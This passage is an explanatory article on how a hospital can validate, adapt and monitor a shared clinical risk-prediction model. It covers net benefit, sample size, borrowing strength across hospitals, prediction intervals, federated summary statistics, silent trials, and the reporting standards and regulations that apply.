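At a threshold probability (p_t) of 20%, the harm of a false alarm is weighted a quarter as much as the benefit of a correct alarm. Giving no alerts has a net benefit of zero.

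The earlier alert, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, has a net benefit of (80 − 90/4)/1,000 = 0.0575 at the hospital where 10% of patients have the outcome, and (16 − 98/4)/1,000 = −0.0085 at the hospital where 2% have it. The second hospital would be better off with no alert, although the model detects the same share of cases at both.

That conclusion depends on what the alert leads to. If it only prompts a nurse to look at the patient again, doctors might accept nine false alarms for each correct one, which means p_t = 10%. The net benefit at the second hospital is then slightly positive, at 0.005. Doctors and patients have to choose p_t because it can't be determined from data alone.

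*Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models* (2026) makes the general point that AUROC and calibration do not account for the decision the model is meant to support. The best option is the one with the highest expected net benefit, even when that estimate is uncertain.

### How many cases are enough?

A hospital can estimate the uncertainty of an AUROC with the Hanley–McNeil formula. With D deaths, S survivors and an AUROC of A, the squared standard error is

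[A(1 − A) + (D − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (S − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (D·S)

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). For A = 0.80, D = 25 and S = 375, the standard error is 0.054, which gives a 95% interval of 0.69 to 0.91.

In the study by Tertulino and colleagues, the smallest clients' test sets contained about 25 deaths. With so few deaths, a single hospital's results are very uncertain, as the middle column shows.

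| Measure and its estimated value | 25 deaths, 375 survivors | 250 deaths, 3,750 survivors |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, 0.80 | 0.69 to 0.91 | 0.77 to 0.83 |
| Observed deaths divided by predicted deaths, 1.0 | 0.68 to 1.46 | 0.89 to 1.13 |
| Calibration slope, 1.0 | 0.61 to 1.39 | 0.88 to 1.12 |
| Sensitivity, 80% | 61% to 91% | 75% to 84% |
| Sensitivity in a group with a fifth of the deaths, 80% | 38% to 96% | 67% to 89% |

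(The slope intervals assume that the predicted log-odds follow a normal distribution among those who die and among those who survive.)

When deaths are rare, adding survivors to the test data barely narrows the confidence interval for the AUROC. With 25 deaths, the interval would still be 0.70 to 0.90 even with an unlimited number of survivors. A hospital that reports only that it tested a model on 10,000 patients has therefore left out the number of deaths, which matters more.

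Two common rules of thumb are to use at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it to estimate the AUROC and calibration slope, and at least 200 of each to plot a calibration curve. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, consider these only a starting point, because the precision of the estimates also depends on the model and the patients. They recommend first choosing how wide the confidence interval can be, then calculating the number of patients needed. They suggest a width of at most 0.1 for the AUROC and 0.3, or more strictly 0.2, for the calibration slope.

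At a hospital with the 6.25% mortality used in the table, their formula for an AUROC of 0.80 gives a required sample of about 1,280 patients, including 80 deaths. Measuring the slope requires a sample with about 170 deaths for a width of 0.3 and 380 for a width of 0.2. A hospital with 400 such patients a year would have 25 deaths a year, so it would need about three years to measure the AUROC well enough and nearly seven to measure the slope to a width of 0.3. By then, the patients in the earliest records might no longer resemble current ones.

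Riley and colleagues use a model for COVID-19 patients to show how smaller samples can mislead. They simulated 100 studies in which the model was perfectly calibrated. Each study had 100 patients, about 43 of whom deteriorated. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed risk ranged from about 0% to 30% across studies. Anyone who saw only one of these studies could easily have concluded that the model was badly calibrated.

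Checking net benefit can require fewer patients than checking calibration precisely, because a hospital has to know only which option is better. In the case study in the 2026 paper on Bayesian calculations, sample sizes based on the value of further information were considerably smaller than those for precise calibration. Riley and colleagues suggest that a reasonable target is an interval for net benefit that excludes zero. For the alert at the 10% hospital, that would take only about 31 patients, including three deaths, but the formula is a large-sample approximation and is unreliable with so few deaths. Meeting the target would also show only that the alert is better than no alert, and a local model might be better still.

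### Borrowing strength from other hospitals

A hospital with 25 deaths does not have to choose between its own noisy result and the federation's average. It can combine them, which statisticians call borrowing strength. Suppose hospital k measures a calibration intercept of α_k with standard error s_k. The average intercept over all hospitals is m, and the true intercepts vary around it with a standard deviation of τ. The combined estimate is

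m + w_k · (α_k − m), with w_k = τ² / (τ² + s_k²)

For example, let α_k = −0.5, m = 0 and τ = 0.2. With 25 deaths, s_k is about 0.22, so the hospital's own result gets a weight of 45% and the combined estimate is −0.23. The hospital would lower its predicted odds by 20%, rather than the 39% estimated from its own data alone. With 250 deaths, the weight rises to 89%, and the hospital would lower the odds by 36%.

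Shahid used the same idea for tumour outlines, with w_k = n_k/(n_k + n_0). The two formulas agree if s_k² = σ²/n_k and n_0 = σ²/τ², where σ² measures how much individual patients vary. When hospitals differ more, τ is larger and n_0 is smaller, so each hospital relies more on its own patients.

The method works well for a typical small hospital but can be inaccurate for an unusual one. If the hospital's true intercept is −0.5, the formula will move its estimate in the wrong direction, towards zero. The formula treats each hospital as a random draw from the same population, so it should not pull a geriatric hospital's estimate towards those of general hospitals without accounting for how they differ.

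Small patient groups raise a similar problem. If each of 20 hospitals has five deaths in a minority group, no hospital can measure the model's sensitivity for that group on its own. Together they have 100 deaths, and a sensitivity of 80% would have a confidence interval of 71% to 87%. But the combined result could hide a hospital where the model fails for that group.

### The average hospital and the next hospital

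A study of several hospitals often reports the average AUROC with a confidence interval. This interval covers the uncertainty about the average. A new hospital needs a prediction interval, which covers the plausible values at a single hospital. With an average AUROC of m and a standard error of SE for that average, the two are

confidence interval: m ± t · SE

prediction interval: m ± t · √(τ² + SE²)

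Here τ is the standard deviation of the true AUROCs between hospitals, and t is about 2.1 with 20 hospitals.

Suppose the average AUROC is 0.80, τ is 0.04 and each hospital's AUROC has a standard error of 0.03. The intervals would then depend on the number of hospitals as follows.

| Hospitals in the study | Confidence interval for the average | Prediction interval for a new hospital |
|---|---|---|
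| 20 | 0.78 to 0.82 | 0.71 to 0.89 |
| 200 | 0.79 to 0.81 | 0.72 to 0.88 |

Adding 180 hospitals makes the average AUROC much more certain, but it hardly narrows the prediction interval for a new hospital, because the model's true performance differs between hospitals. In the 20-hospital study, a new hospital has about a one in eight chance of a true AUROC below 0.75. With only five hospitals, the prediction interval would run from 0.65 to 0.95, which is too wide to help with a decision.

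Measured AUROCs vary partly because hospitals really differ and partly by chance, so using their full spread as τ would make the prediction interval too wide. Debray, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, point to random-effects models, which estimate τ after allowing for the uncertainty in each hospital's AUROC. A prediction interval is also reliable only if the new hospital resembles those in the study. Results from 20 large American teaching hospitals would be a poor guide to how the model would perform at a rural clinic in Brazil.

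### What hospitals can calculate without sharing records

A hospital can do all the calculations for its own patients without sending any data elsewhere. For most measures, hospitals can combine their results across the federation by sharing only summaries.

| Measure | What each hospital sends |
|---|---|
| Observed and predicted numbers of outcomes, Brier score | Counts and sums |
| Sensitivity, false alarms, net benefit | Counts at the chosen threshold |
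| AUROC within each hospital | One AUROC and its standard error |
| Calibration intercept and slope | Gradients for two numbers, over several rounds |
| AUROC or AUPRC over all patients | Predicted risks, or a histogram of them |

All of these can give the same answer as pooled records, except histograms, which give an approximation. The overall AUROC is harder to calculate because it compares patients at different hospitals. Histograms show which range each patient's risk falls in, but not how two patients in the same range rank. If the server counts such pairs as half correct and they make up 4% of all pairs, the AUROC is wrong by at most 0.02.

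Tertulino and colleagues explain that hospitals could fit Platt scaling by averaging gradients, much as they trained the model. They suggest calculating AUPRC by combining the risks or histograms with secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the total to the server. In Shahid's method for tumour outlines, each institution sends a curve of 200 numbers, which takes up less than a kilobyte.

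Summaries can still identify patients. If a hospital reports that the model missed the only death among its Asian patients, someone who knows the family could identify the patient. Secure aggregation or a minimum group size would reduce this risk, but either would also hide the hospital's own result from the other hospitals.

### A silent trial

In a silent trial, the model runs on data from current patients, but doctors do not see its predictions. The hospital later compares the predictions with what happened. It can also check things that it could not check with old records, such as whether laboratory results arrive in time, whether the software converts units correctly, and how many alerts a ward would receive in a night.

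Some of these problems show up quickly. At the hospital with a 2% outcome rate, the alert should go off for 11.4% of patients. After 400 patients, the hospital would know its actual alert rate to within about 3 percentage points, so a rate of 20% would reveal a fault. But only about eight of those patients would have the outcome, which is far too few to measure sensitivity. The plan for a silent trial therefore needs to set a number of outcomes as well as a number of weeks.

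A silent trial also cannot show whether doctors will respond sensibly to the alerts or whether patients will benefit. Testing that requires a study in which doctors use the model. But a silent trial protects patients from faults in the software, and it provides a record of the model's performance before anyone acts on its alerts.

### Accept, recalibrate, personalise or refuse

The hospital should write down its rules before seeing the results, including the smallest gain that would justify the work. No standard fixes the cut-offs, but these rules would be reasonable:

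| Result at the hospital | Decision |
|---|---|
| Net benefit is at least as high as with the best alternative, the risks are about right, and no patient group has clearly worse errors | Accept this version of the model |
| The model ranks patients well, but its risks are too high or too low | Recalibrate, then choose and test the threshold again |
| The local model ranks patients clearly better, and the hospital has enough cases to adapt the shared one | Personalise the shared model, or keep the local one |
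| An important input is missing, the outcome has a different meaning, or net benefit is not positive even after recalibration | Refuse |
| There are too few cases to tell | Wait, or limit the model to uses where errors do little harm |

The number of cases also determines how much of the model a hospital should change. With 25 deaths, it can shift all the risks up or down, preferably using data from other hospitals to make the estimate more stable. Changing the slope as well would mostly reflect chance, since the interval for the slope runs from 0.61 to 1.39. Fine-tuning a neural network changes thousands of parameters and needs even more cases. After any of these changes, the hospital has to test the model again on patients whose data it did not use to make them.

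If the model performs worse for one patient group, the hospital needs to find out why before deciding whether to use it. If the predicted risks are too low only for that group, recalibrating the model within the group may fix the problem. If the model cannot distinguish higher-risk from lower-risk patients in that group, better average performance for everyone else does not make it suitable for them.

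The last row will apply to many small hospitals, which are also most likely to gain from a shared model. Such a hospital can check whether the alert would still be worth having at the lower end of the prediction interval. If it would, and the alert only prompts an extra examination, using the model is a reasonable risk. Using the same model to withhold treatment would require much better evidence.

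### Monitoring after the model goes live

Outcome rates change over time. At the Florida institution, the share of patients needing intensive care rose from 15% to 25%. The hospital should keep comparing predicted with observed outcome rates, and track the alert rate and the share of missing inputs. If predicted and observed rates rise together, the hospital is probably seeing sicker patients and the predicted risks may still be accurate. If only the observed rate rises, the model probably needs recalibration.

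Small changes take time to detect. A hospital that sees 500 patients a quarter and expects 50 deaths will usually have between 37 and 63 if nothing has changed. If mortality rises from 10% to 12%, it will have about 60 deaths, which is within that range. Over a year, it will have about 240 deaths instead of 200, which is outside the usual range of 174 to 226, so it would probably notice. Frequent checks also cause false alarms. With a 5% chance of one each quarter, the hospital can expect about one every five years even if the model works perfectly.

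A model can look less accurate when its alerts lead to treatment that saves patients. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 100 of 1,000 patients would die without treatment, and its alert flags 80 of them and 90 patients who would survive. If treatment saves half of the 80, only 60 patients die, so the model seems to overestimate risk. Its measured sensitivity falls from 80% to 67%, because 40 of the 60 patients who died had an alert. The share of alerts followed by death falls from 47% to 24%.

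If the hospital recalibrated the model on those results, the model would predict lower risks for the patients the alert was saving, and some would no longer get an alert. To avoid this, the hospital can record which treatments followed an alert and compare the results with those of the silent trial. It can also compare them with results from federation members that have not yet switched the alert on. If deaths at those hospitals still match the predictions, treatment is a likely explanation for the drop.

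A new version of the shared model needs new tests. Further training can improve the model's average performance across hospitals while making it worse at one of them, so no hospital should install an update automatically.

### What reporting standards and the law require

Only one of the five documents and authorities below explicitly calls for performance results from each hospital, and it applies to how researchers write up a study.

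| | Who has to act | What it covers | Results for each hospital? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Researchers | Reporting of cases, accuracy, patient groups and recalibration | Only if the researchers examined differences |
| TRIPOD-Cluster | Researchers | The same topics, with attention to differences between sites | Yes, with uncertainty intervals |
| PROBAST+AI | Reviewers and other readers | Risk of bias, and whether the study fits the intended use | It rates studies and cannot make them publish anything |
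| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Manufacturers | Evidence before sale, and planned changes | Not for every hospital that uses the model |
| EU AI Act | Providers and, for some duties, hospitals | Data, accuracy, instructions and monitoring | Not for every hospital that uses the model |

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) provides a checklist of 27 main items for studies of prediction models. It includes the number of outcomes from each data source and confidence intervals for important patient groups. But studies have to report differences between hospitals only "if examined". For further details, the checklist refers readers to TRIPOD-Cluster, a checklist by Debray and colleagues that covers performance overall and in each cluster, which can be a hospital, and the results of recalibration in each cluster.

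TRIPOD+AI and TRIPOD-Cluster cover what researchers report, not how they build or test a model, and neither guarantees complete results. Tertulino and colleagues say they followed the relevant items of both, yet they reported calibration only for all patients pooled together. A federation could require a table of results by hospital in its founding agreement, which would bind its members more firmly than a checklist.

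*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging studies after publication. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it, according to *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, a review that used it. A model can work badly at a particular hospital even if its study does well on every question.

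The FDA regulates software that counts as a medical device. American law exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions if the doctors can review the basis for its recommendations, but not software that analyses medical images or signals such as ECGs. An imaging model is therefore more likely to need FDA review than one that uses laboratory results. If the FDA approves a manufacturer's plan for later changes, such as retraining the model or adapting it to individual sites, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

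The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats an AI medical device as high-risk if medical-device law requires an outside body to assess it. The provider must state the model's accuracy in the instructions and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. The hospital must follow the instructions and monitor the model in use. A hospital that substantially modifies the model can take on the provider's legal duties, so it should get legal advice before fine-tuning. In late 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying and easing these rules for medical devices, so hospitals need to check which duties currently apply.
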